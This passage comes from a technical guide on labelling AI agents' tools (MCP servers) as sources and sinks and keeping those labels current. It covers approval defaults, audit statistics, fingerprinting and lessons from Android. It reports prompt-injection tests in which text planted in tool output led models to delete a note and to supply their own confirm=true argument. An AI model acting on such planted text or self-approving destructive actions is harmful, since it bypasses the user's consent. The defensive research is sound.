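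Suppose `summarise_thread` has returned a summary and the assistant tries to email it to the supplier. APPA must determine whether the supplier may read it. It looks for a labelling procedure, such as a fixed rule or a classifier, that the company has registered for this purpose. The company also limits how permissive the resulting label can be. If the limit is "employees only", even a classifier that an attacker has fooled can't clear the summary for the supplier. If there is no suitable procedure, APPA blocks the email.

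Kravchenko and colleagues prove that postponing the decision on how to label a tool doesn't weaken the check, as long as the procedure never returns a label more permissive than the correct one. Any call that passes would also have passed if someone had labelled every tool in advance.

The method handles unknown sources better than unknown sinks. It can stop the assistant from emailing the summary, but if nobody has declared that `summarise_thread` itself sends data out, APPA has no requirement to check before that call, so the upload would presumably go ahead.

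The host can usually determine where an unknown tool runs. If `summarise_thread` runs on a remote server, calling it sends the thread to the server's operator, whatever the code does next. The host can therefore treat every remote tool as an external sink, without waiting for anyone to examine it, unless the operator is inside the trusted boundary.

### What hosts do today

*When Neither Side Confirms*, a study from November 2026, measured how hosts and tool servers handle destructive tools. The researchers read the code of 1,000 repositories from MCP's official registry, made up of the 200 with the most stars and 800 drawn at random from the rest. They also traced what 41 open-source hosts do when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool under the default settings. The hosts were 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs) for building agents.

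Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step, so they in effect treat every tool as neutral. Seven ask the user before ordinary calls. The other two are the coding agents Codex CLI, which decides from the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code, which uses a language model as a classifier. In the remaining 39 hosts, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing on the path the researchers examined, because the hosts either asked anyway or ignored the annotation.

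The researchers estimate that servers require no confirmation for 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). Most of the rest require only something the model can supply itself, such as the argument `confirm=true`. In one set of live tests, text planted in a tool's output led models to try to delete a note 169 times. In 127 of those attempts, the models set this argument and deleted the note, although the planted text didn't mention the argument. A confirmation therefore protects the user only if the answer comes from outside the model.

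#### Tools that look harmless

The researchers wrote a rule-based extractor to find destructive tools. It flagged a tool if its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send", if its annotation or description suggested permanent damage, or if its code asked for confirmation. They tested the extractor on 40 of the repositories by having two language models list every tool. Of 1,519 tools, 319 were destructive, and the extractor missed 265 of those (83%). It never found 131 of the missed tools in the code, often because the project registered its tools in an unusual way. It found the other 134 but did not flag them.

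A check that used the extractor's flags and treated every other tool as neutral would leave about five in six destructive tools unchecked, so a list of dangerous tools needs a cautious default for tools that aren't on it. The researchers built the extractor to draw a sample, not to protect users, and a purpose-built classifier might do better.

#### The effect of a cautious default

The researchers paired 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve a call. They then estimated the effect of three changes. One of these involves elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server put a question to the user through the host. The table gives the percentages for the 25 applications:

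| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses the call | User is asked about a flagged but harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 0.7 | 32.5 |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Hosts ask about every tool not annotated as safe | 5.4 | 0.7 | 82.6 |
| Servers refuse unless the user answers their question | 0.0 | 71.0 | 32.5 |

In the third row, "safe" means the tool's author has marked it as read-only or non-destructive. This cautious default follows MCP's rule that a tool without annotations counts as destructive. It removes more than 90% of the unapproved pairs, but prompts the user about harmless tools in two and a half times as many pairs.

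The last row shows why refusals should happen in the host. Most hosts don't pass servers' questions on to the user, so a server that required an answer would often refuse calls the user wanted. Across all 41 hosts, in 14.4% of the pairs the server would refuse a call that the user had already approved in the host, because it couldn't see the approval.

The 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose developers marked them as safe. It is an optimistic estimate because it covers only tools that the extractor flagged. Adding the destructive tools it missed raises the figure to 10.6% across all 41 hosts. This is still a lower bound, because the researchers assumed that the missed tools had no annotations and that a cautious host would therefore ask about them. They also assumed that no server mislabels its tools on purpose.

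The measure of needless questions is also incomplete. The 82.6% covers only harmless tools that the extractor had flagged, and the extractor flagged only 1,995 of the 16,711 tools it found. A cautious host would also ask about any unflagged harmless tool that had no annotations. The study counts pairs of hosts and tools, not calls, so a tool that an agent uses a hundred times a day has the same weight as one it never uses. The study also doesn't measure whether people read the questions before approving.

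"Destructive" also doesn't mean the same as "sink". The study's definition covers any tool that could permanently erase or replace data, transfer money, send messages or execute whatever command it receives. This includes `send_email`, but not a tool such as `fetch_url` that can leak a secret in a web address. The definition also excludes changes that are easy to reverse, although two human annotators found that the models had labelled some of those as destructive. A source counts only if it also does something destructive. The 5.4% therefore can't be used to estimate how many sinks would remain unguarded.

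### Tools that nobody can label in advance

Reviewing tools before use works only if they already exist at review time and do roughly the same thing on each call. `run_shell` is a known tool, but what it does depends on the command it is given. Assigning it all four roles is correct, but the check would then interrupt nearly every command.

Flowsh avoids this problem by asking the user about a command's effects. It holds back the command's file changes until the command finishes, then lists any protected files that would change and asks whether to apply the changes. One answer covers all the file changes, since applying only some could leave a project broken. If Flowsh has blocked a network request, the agent can ask for permission to contact that destination and try again. If Flowsh fails to record which files a command opened, it assumes the strictest label.

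Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 19 prompt-injection cases with no person available to approve anything. No attack succeeded, even when an attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. The same approach could confine an unknown tool on the user's computer, including a local version of `summarise_thread` that tries to upload the thread, but it can't observe what a remote server does with the data it receives.

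#### Tools made during a session

An agent can also write a tool while it works. Suppose the inbox assistant writes `chase_suppliers`, which emails every supplier with a late delivery. No reviewer has seen it, and its name has no obvious verb for sending.

*Agent libOS* describes a system in which a new tool brings no new permissions. The tool's code runs in a restricted environment and can affect anything outside it only through requests to the system, which go through the same checks as requests from built-in tools. If the assistant isn't allowed to email a particular address, it still can't after writing the tool `chase_suppliers`, so the system doesn't need a label for the new tool.

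In a test with 33 tasks, this system allowed no unauthorised effects among 119. A simpler version, which asked for confirmation around each tool instead of checking the underlying operation, allowed 20 among 64. The simpler version was deliberately basic, and the tasks followed scripts instead of a model's decisions. The result is good evidence that the check's position matters, but it doesn't show how often real agents would cause harm.

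#### Bundled skills

Skills are hard to label because they combine instructions in ordinary language with code and references to other tools. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) points out that established code analysers weren't designed for this mix, though their methods for tracing data from sources to sinks can be adapted.

Even scanners that detect the same risk may rate it differently. In skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026), a Snyk scanner rated a skill for Microsoft's Agent Framework as medium risk because outside text could influence the agent. Another skills.sh *Security Audit* (2026), from the Agent Trust Hub scanner on the same day, also reported that outside text could enter and that the framework could run code, but rated the skill safe. Whether a host admitted this skill would therefore depend on whether it accepted any single "safe" rating or required one from every scanner.

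Agent libOS treats skills the same way it treats new tools. Loading a skill can show the model more tools, but doesn't give it permission to use them. This limits what a bad skill can do without anyone having to predict how the model will interpret the skill's instructions.

### Restricting destinations or restricting tools

Agent libOS applies its default to the destination. A destination with no rule counts as untrusted and, under the default settings, may receive only data of normal sensitivity. The host's owner maintains the rules, so the model can't mark a destination as trusted. The owner must add a rule permitting the destination to receive more sensitive data before any is sent, and a one-off approval can't replace that rule.

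Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, applies the default to the tool instead. For each server, the host keeps a closed list of tools that the agent may use, and refuses any other tool before contacting the server. The host can't use a server that has no entry. It also uses a fixed set of trusted keys to check a signed statement of how sensitive the data sent to the server may be.

Metere's main example is Google's Gmail server. The list allows tools such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`, and the host refuses a request for `delete_everything` even if the server offers it. Google doesn't publish the required signed statement, so the host relies on a signed extension from the software's own developer. The stricter of the two versions of Metere's software blocks any server that fails the signature check, while the other warns and lets the host proceed.

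In Metere's tests, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names to try to get past the list, and the host refused all of them, as one would expect from a check that accepts only exact matches. This confirms that the list works as intended, but not that the tools on it are safe. Somebody still has to decide whether `create_draft` belongs on the list, and a listed tool may later change while keeping its name.

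Metere's host would refuse a call to `summarise_thread` until someone added the tool to the list. The agent couldn't use it immediately in Agent libOS either, because the host must first register MCP tools. Once the tool was available, Metere's host would allow the call if the server had a high enough clearance, whereas Agent libOS would check the thread's sensitivity against the rule for that destination. Without such a rule, Agent libOS would block a confidential thread but could let an ordinary one through. Many private emails might count as ordinary if nobody had labelled them, so this default depends on cautious labelling.

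A closed list is the better default for outside tool servers, because reviewers can examine those tools before the agent uses them. It's less useful for `chase_suppliers`, a tool that the assistant writes itself and that belongs to no server. In that case, a rule about permitted recipients can still stop an email to a stranger, whatever the tool's name.

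## How can the classification be kept complete and current?

Maintainers can keep a classification complete by comparing it with an inventory of the tools their agents can call, and by auditing the tools labelled neutral. To keep it current, they also have to notice when a tool changes and review it again. Software can easily detect a change in a tool's definition, but it's much harder to detect when a remote tool's behaviour changes and its definition stays the same.

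### Coverage and recall

An organisation's classification is complete when it covers every tool its agents can call: functions in its own code, tools built into the host, and tools offered by connected servers. MCP's official registry can't supply this list. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026, and none contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. The organisation has to query each server for its tools, using the same accounts as its agents.

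Coverage by tools is the share of the inventory that somebody has examined and labelled. Coverage by calls is the share of the agents' calls that go to those tools. Suppose a company has labelled 180 of its 200 tools, but 4,000 of its agents' 10,000 weekly calls go to `run_shell`, one of the 20 unlabelled tools. The company has covered 90% of its tools and at most 60% of its calls.

Coverage by calls shows which new labels would spare users the most interruptions. It's a poor measure of safety, though, because an attacker can pick a tool that agents rarely use. If nobody has labelled `delete_repository` and no agent has called it this year, the missing label doesn't lower coverage by calls.

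Neither kind of coverage measures whether the labels are right. Labeling all 200 tools neutral would give 100% coverage by either measure, but zero recall for sources and sinks.

### Auditing the neutral tools

If the labeller misses a tool's only role, the tool ends up classified as neutral, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. A random sample can show how many such tools there are.

Suppose the maintainers have labelled 7,000 tools neutral. They draw 300 at random, examine them carefully, and find that six are really sources or sinks. That is 2% of the sample, so about 140 of the 7,000 are probably wrong. Six errors are few, however, so the estimate is rough. The Wilson interval, which works well for rare events, gives the plausible range:

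$$\frac{1}{n + z^2}\left(k + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of errors found, $n$ is the sample size, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $k = 6$ and $n = 300$, the range is 0.92% to 4.29%, or about 64 to 301 tools.

Kraishan used the same formula to audit a security scanner. Of 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, two contained a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7% with an interval from 0.5% to 5.9%.

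The audit also gives an estimate of recall. If the classification correctly marks another 1,000 tools as sources or sinks, it has found about 1,000 of 1,140, or 88%. Using the ends of the interval instead gives a recall between 77% and 94%. A sample of 1,200 tools with 24 errors would narrow the interval to between 94 and 207 missed tools. Even if the reviewers had found no errors among the first 300, the upper end of the interval would still be nearly 90 missed tools among the 7,000.

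The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If the auditors read the same descriptions as the original labellers, they will overlook the same hidden uploads, and the estimate will be too low however many tools they check, so they should read the code where they can. They should also sample individual tools rather than whole servers. Sampling whole servers is more convenient, but labelling errors cluster by server, so the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. A sample of neutral tools also can't reveal a sink that should have been labelled a source as well. Finding those errors requires a separate sample of tools that already have a role.

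### How often tools change

A correct classification goes out of date as servers add tools, rewrite definitions, or change a tool's code without changing its definition. Several 2026 studies measured some of these changes, but each tracked something slightly different.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official MCP registry for 89 days, from the end of April to late July, as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed their registry entry in some way, and 3.3% changed the description. Three quarters of servers never changed their entry, while the 5% that changed theirs most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

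Because of this concentration, extrapolating from the daily rate overstates how many servers change over a month. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If those changes were spread randomly across servers, $1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$ would have changed within a month, three times the true share. The share of servers that ever change, however, understates the review work, because a reviewer has to look again each time the same server changes. Bharti counted 38.7 changed descriptions a day at the end of the period, and points out that an estimate based on that share would have been only about 20.

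Kraishan reports a higher figure, but only for the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, of which 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address. Most servers in the registry have only one version, so those that changed make up 21% of the total. The 370 servers that kept their registry name but moved to a different internet host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but a migration and a takeover look the same in the registry. In either case, a label stored under the registry name would carry over to the new host, while one stored under the address would not.

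Both studies cover registry entries, which describe a whole server in at most 100 characters. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing servers, is closer to what a labeller needs because it compared the tools themselves. By the latest versions, server developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. These figures cover a series of releases, so they can't be converted to a monthly rate. But if they are typical, more than half of a classification's entries will eventually need a new review or removal. Remote servers also disappear. The share that were valid fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

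Changes in behaviour are the hardest to count. *ProbeID* (2026) tested 59 read-only tools on 18 servers, making each call three times to measure how much the answers normally vary. A day later, answers from four tools differed by more than this normal variation. Three of them were on a weather server, where answers are expected to change, and a new forecast doesn't change whether a tool is a source or a sink. The test therefore shows that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same, but it doesn't measure how often a tool's role changes.

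A reviewer could check a new server again after a week and less often after that, because changes seem to become less frequent over time. In a group of servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

### Detecting the changes

For each tool, the host can compute a fingerprint from everything the server publishes about it:

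```
definition  = name, description, inputs, outputs, annotations
text        = definition as JSON, with sorted keys and uniform spacing
fingerprint = SHA-256(text)
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that in practice never gives two different texts the same fingerprint. If the maintainers of `format_date` add a public holiday lookup and mention it in the description, the fingerprint changes and the host sends the tool back for review. Until the review is finished, the host should keep any source or sink roles the tool had, remove its neutral label, and treat it like any other unknown tool.

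When Bharti compared an existing scanner's verdicts with the registry, 34 of the 781 apparent changes came only from differences in how two programs handled whitespace. In 379 of the 747 real mismatches, the verdict was out of date from the start because the scanner had judged an old copy of the registry. A labeller should therefore fingerprint the exact text under review and record when the host fetched it.

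A fingerprint can't reveal a change in the code. If a server runs on the organisation's own machines, the host can also allow only one version of its package, but the package may still rely on an outside service that changes. In *MCPS*, Sharif (2026) proposes signing MCP tool definitions. A signature would show who published a definition and that nobody had altered it since, but the publisher could still sign a false description.

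An MCP server can also notify a host when its tool list changes. According to Model Context Protocol's July 2026 changelog, the host now has to request these notices by opening a `subscriptions/listen` request. After a notice, it has to fetch the list again and compare fingerprints to find which tools changed. Every tool list must also include a `ttlMs` field, the number of milliseconds for which the host can treat the list as fresh. A host therefore no longer needs to hold a connection open to learn about changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the value is 3,600,000, though, the host may be using a list that is an hour old. A dishonest server can also set a long period and send no notices, so the host should set its own upper limit on that period.

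For remote tools, the host can repeat a set of harmless test calls on a schedule. Suppose it does this every $T$ days, each round has a probability $s$ of revealing a certain change, and the change happens at a random moment. The average delay before the host detects it is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Weekly tests that always reveal a change detect it after 3.5 days on average, or 10.5 days if each test has only a half chance of revealing it. Some changes never show up in the results. If the operator of a remote `format_date` starts keeping a copy of every input, the tool still returns the same dates, so testing it more often won't help. It's safer to label a remote tool by who operates it than to rely on these tests.

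Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its fingerprint changes and also rechecking the whole collection on a schedule. For 19,000 servers, checking them all weekly means about 2,700 checks a day, and monthly about 630. Bharti also tested ranking servers by their past changes and rechecking only the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later, mainly because few servers had any earlier description changes to rank. About half of all the servers that changed their descriptions had joined the registry after the ranking, so it couldn't have included them.

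| Remedy | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the definition | Changed text, inputs, outputs or annotations | New code behind the same definition |
| Fixed package version | New code in a local server | Changes in outside services that the code uses |
| MCP's change notices | A changed list, soon after the change | Servers that send no notices; new code |
| Repeated tests | Changes that show in the results | Copies sent elsewhere; inputs that nobody tested |
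| Scheduled sweep | Changed definitions that the notices missed | Changes since the last sweep; new code |

### How much work is it?

At 21 seconds per tool, the average in Zhao and colleagues' review, labelling the 98,291 tools in the largest registry census would take

$$\frac{98{,}291 \times 21}{3{,}600} \approx 573 \text{ hours},$$

or about 14 working weeks for one person. Two independent labellers would need 1,147 hours between them. These are low estimates, since Zhao and colleagues' reviewers were checking a model's answers against descriptions, and reading code takes longer.

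Keeping the labels current takes less time. If tools changed at the 11.9% monthly rate that Bharti found for registry entries, reviewing each changed tool once would take about 68 hours a month, and tools that changed more than once would add some time. An organisation with 200 tools would have about 24 to review each month, which would take eight minutes at the same speed. The true rate for tools may be several times higher, but the job would still be small. For a single organisation, the hard part is probably remembering to do it. Only someone who maintains a shared list for everybody needs a paid team, and they can start with the tools that agents call most.

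### How Android's lists aged

Security researchers faced a similar problem with Android. To find apps that leak personal data, an analyser needs a list of which system methods (functions that apps can call) return private data and which send data out. Android 4.2 had about 110,000 public methods, too many to label by hand. Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden (2014), in *A Machine-learning Approach for Classifying and Categorizing Android Sources and Sinks*, labelled 779 of them and trained a classifier, SuSi, to label the rest. SuSi used 144 clues, such as whether a method's name began with "get" and whether something the method read reached its return value. On labelled methods held out from training, its precision and recall were both about 92%.

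SuSi improved on handwritten lists. Rasthofer and colleagues checked three existing analysers, and all three missed the method that returns a phone's Wi-Fi hardware address, which malware was already sending to remote servers. But SuSi gave each method only one label, even the few that were both sources and sinks, because there were too few of those to train a separate class. Giving each tool only one label would do much more harm with agents, whose tools often have several roles.

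The list started to go out of date with the next version of Android. Paderborn University's *These are the Android Sources and Sinks Nobody was Looking at* calls sources and sinks "a moving target" because new versions regularly add methods. By Android 11, released in 2020, developers had access to more than 210,000 methods.

The SuSi program also became outdated. According to its project page, running it on a new Android version requires a complete system file from a phone or an emulator, along with hand-labelled examples. *Deserialization Gadget Chains are not a Pathological Problem in Android* (2025) reports that its researchers couldn't run SuSi on a recent version because they could no longer find the old release of another program needed to build it. They instead used SuSi's published list for Android 4.2, which was more than ten years old and gave them 2,948 sink methods, and added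 others from permission markings in Android's source code.

Other researchers tried to replace SuSi. *Statically Detecting Buffer Overflow in Cross-language Android Applications* (2023) trained new classifiers on SuSi's clues and applied one to Android 11. Samhi, Kober and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, CoDoC, in *Negative Results of Fusing Code and Documentation* (2023). They thought SuSi's definition of a source was too broad for finding privacy leaks, because SuSi had labelled as a source a method that turns a fraction into a whole number. They wrote a stricter definition, labelled 1,015 methods, and trained a neural network on each method's code and documentation.

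CoDoC reached 91% precision and recall in the laboratory, compared with 87% for SuSi trained on the same examples. But when Samhi and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen sources and 100 sinks from CoDoC's output for the Android framework, 90 of the sources and 56 of the sinks were wrong.

One reason for the collapse is that true sources are rare. In the training data, 231 of the 1,015 methods were sources. CoDoC's precision of 82% and recall of 88% on sources imply that it wrongly gave the label to about 5.7% of the other methods. If only 1% of all the methods in Android were sources, the same error rates would give

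$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.88}{0.01 \times 0.88 + 0.99 \times 0.057} \approx 13\%.$$

That is close to the observed 10%, but rarity can't explain everything. CoDoC classified 15,105 methods as sources, roughly a third of the 46,034 that Samhi and colleagues had collected for it and about five times as many as these error rates predict. It must also have made more mistakes on unfamiliar methods. The training examples may be the reason. All the neutral ones came from SuSi's lists of suspected sources and sinks, so they included few of the ordinary methods that make up most of Android. Someone testing a classifier for agents' tools should therefore draw the test tools at random from the whole inventory, including ordinary ones.

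A few wrong labels caused most of the false reports. When Samhi and colleagues used CoDoC's list to analyse 500 popular apps, 72% of the 71,211 reported flows started at one mislabelled method, which only turns assembled text into an ordinary string. A maintainer who started by reviewing the labels behind the most reports would have found the error at once.

GitHub's code analyser CodeQL keeps its labels as rows in data files, which people can correct one at a time. Each row lists a method, the input or output the label applies to, the kind of source or sink, and where the row came from. CodeQL can use the row's origin to settle conflicts. For example, it ignores an automatically generated summary of how data flows through a method if a person has marked that method as neutral. Otherwise it combines the rows from all files, so a company can add its own sources without editing GitHub's. A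 project can also choose whether to count only data from the network as untrusted, or local files and databases too, without changing the shared labels.

GitHub distributes the rows in numbered packages. *Module ExternalFlow*, for example, belongs to version 9.3.4 of the Java package, which comes with a changelog. Keeping labels this way lets people fix a wrong one without rebuilding an old classifier. It doesn't make the labels complete, though, and GitHub warns that the format may still change.

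### Looking after the list

The entries in agentic-guard's data file are patterns for names, so they can't record what somebody found out about a particular tool. A fuller record for the local version of `format_date` might look like this:

```
- server: dates-tools (local package)
  version: 1.4.2
  tool: format_date
  fingerprint: sha256:41c7...
  roles:
    untrusted_source: no
    private_source: no
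    external_sink: no
    effect_sink: no
  reason: computes its output from its input alone
  evidence: read the handler and the functions it calls
  labelled_by: [reviewer A, reviewer B]
  reviewed: 2026-12-01
  review_again: 2027-03-01
```

If an answer is missing, that role is still unknown. The reason and evidence let a later reviewer check the decision without starting again. If the maintainers keep the file under version control, they can see which label a check used on the day of an incident.

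Projects need their own overrides to account for local settings, such as a limit on who `send_email` can write to. Each override should record the setting that justifies it and stop applying if that setting or the tool's fingerprint changes. CodeQL's practice of combining rows works well for adding roles, but removing a role requires an explicit exception that reviewers can see.

Two people should independently label at least a sample of the tools, and they should measure their agreement before discussing the labels. Kraishan used a single labeller, and so could not measure agreement. In Samhi and colleagues' project, two people labelled the methods and reported perfect agreement, but they calculated it after reviewing each other's results together.

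A second labeller also helps to estimate what both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 sinks and the other 36, and 30 are the same. Together they have found 46. If their errors are independent, the second person found 30 of the first one's 40, or 75%, so the 36 are probably about 75% of all the sinks:

$$\frac{40 \times 36}{30} = 48$$

About two sinks are therefore still missing. The number is probably higher, because both people tend to miss a sink that the description doesn't mention.

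The maintainers also need regression tests, which repeat old cases after every change to check that nothing has broken. These could include tools that once caused errors, such as `mark_unread_email` and `process`, and complete agents with known results. If someone edits a pattern and the check no longer reports the inbox assistant, the test fails before the change reaches users. People will gradually tune the classifier to these cases, so passing them is weak evidence that it classifies new tools correctly, and the random audits are still necessary.

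Finally, tool authors and users need a way to dispute a label. An author may know that an apparent upload goes to the customer's own server, and a user may have seen a supposedly neutral tool send an email. As with automatic labelling, removing a role should be harder than adding one, and here it should require evidence and a second reviewer. The classification's maintainers should also tell authors how their tools are labelled. Bharti found that the descriptions of servers with a public warning changed no more often than those of other servers, possibly because the publishers never saw the warning.

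### When the categories change

Several proposals would fill gaps in MCP's four annotations:

| Proposal | What it would add | Bearing on the four roles |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and Sensitivity Annotations (SEP-1913) | Labels on the data a tool returns, such as `sensitiveHint` and `privateHint` | Private and untrusted sources, result by result |
| `egressHint` | Whether a tool can send data outside the system | External sink |
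| `reversibleHint` | Whether someone can undo the tool's effects | Grades an effect sink |
| Tool Resolution (SEP-1862) | Information about a call with particular arguments, before it runs | Tools such as `run_shell`, whose roles depend on the command |

According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* discussion, SEP-1913 would also allow a separate label for each item in a mixed result, such as a list of search results. As the labels spread, a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, much like session taint (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server would still supply the labels, so a dishonest one could mark stolen text as trusted.

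None of these proposals became part of the July 2026 version of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 as drafts, along with a broader set of annotations (SEP-1984) and a proposal about model preferences (SEP-2417). The charter set up an Interest Group to consider them together, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, who also wrote SEP-1913. The group can recommend changes but not adopt them. It has not yet decided whether the protocol should have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary, and whether annotations should be able to change between calls.

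In March 2026, Model Context Protocol published five questions for judging a new annotation, as a starting point for the group. They are paraphrased here and applied to `egressHint`, with answers that are inferences:

1. **What would a client do differently?** It could ask the user before a tool sends anything out in a session that has read private data.
2. **Does the client have to trust the server?** It can act on a warning from a stranger, but not on a stranger's assurance that a tool sends nothing.
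3. **Could the existing `_meta` field do the job?** This field holds an organisation's own extra information. It would work for a company that runs both the host and the servers, but other hosts wouldn't know to read it.
4. **Does it help with combinations of tools?** Yes, since an external sink can leak secrets only if the agent also has a private source.
5. **Is it a hint or a contract?** It's a hint. A company that needs a guarantee has to block the tool's network access.

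The first question is a good test for any category, including ones an organisation defines itself. If no check would behave differently because of a label, reviewers shouldn't spend time assigning it.

Adding even a useful category means classifying existing tools again. If `egressHint` took over part of the meaning of `openWorldHint`, someone would have to decide which open-world tools can send data out, because the old value wouldn't show this. In the registry census, the most common annotation pattern, which includes `openWorldHint: true`, covered 39.9% of tools. Reviewing those roughly 39,000 tools at 21 seconds each would take about 229 hours. Maintainers who had already recorded the four roles separately could fill in most of the new values automatically. They would also have at least twelve months to convert old values, because MCP now keeps deprecated features in the specification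 for that long.
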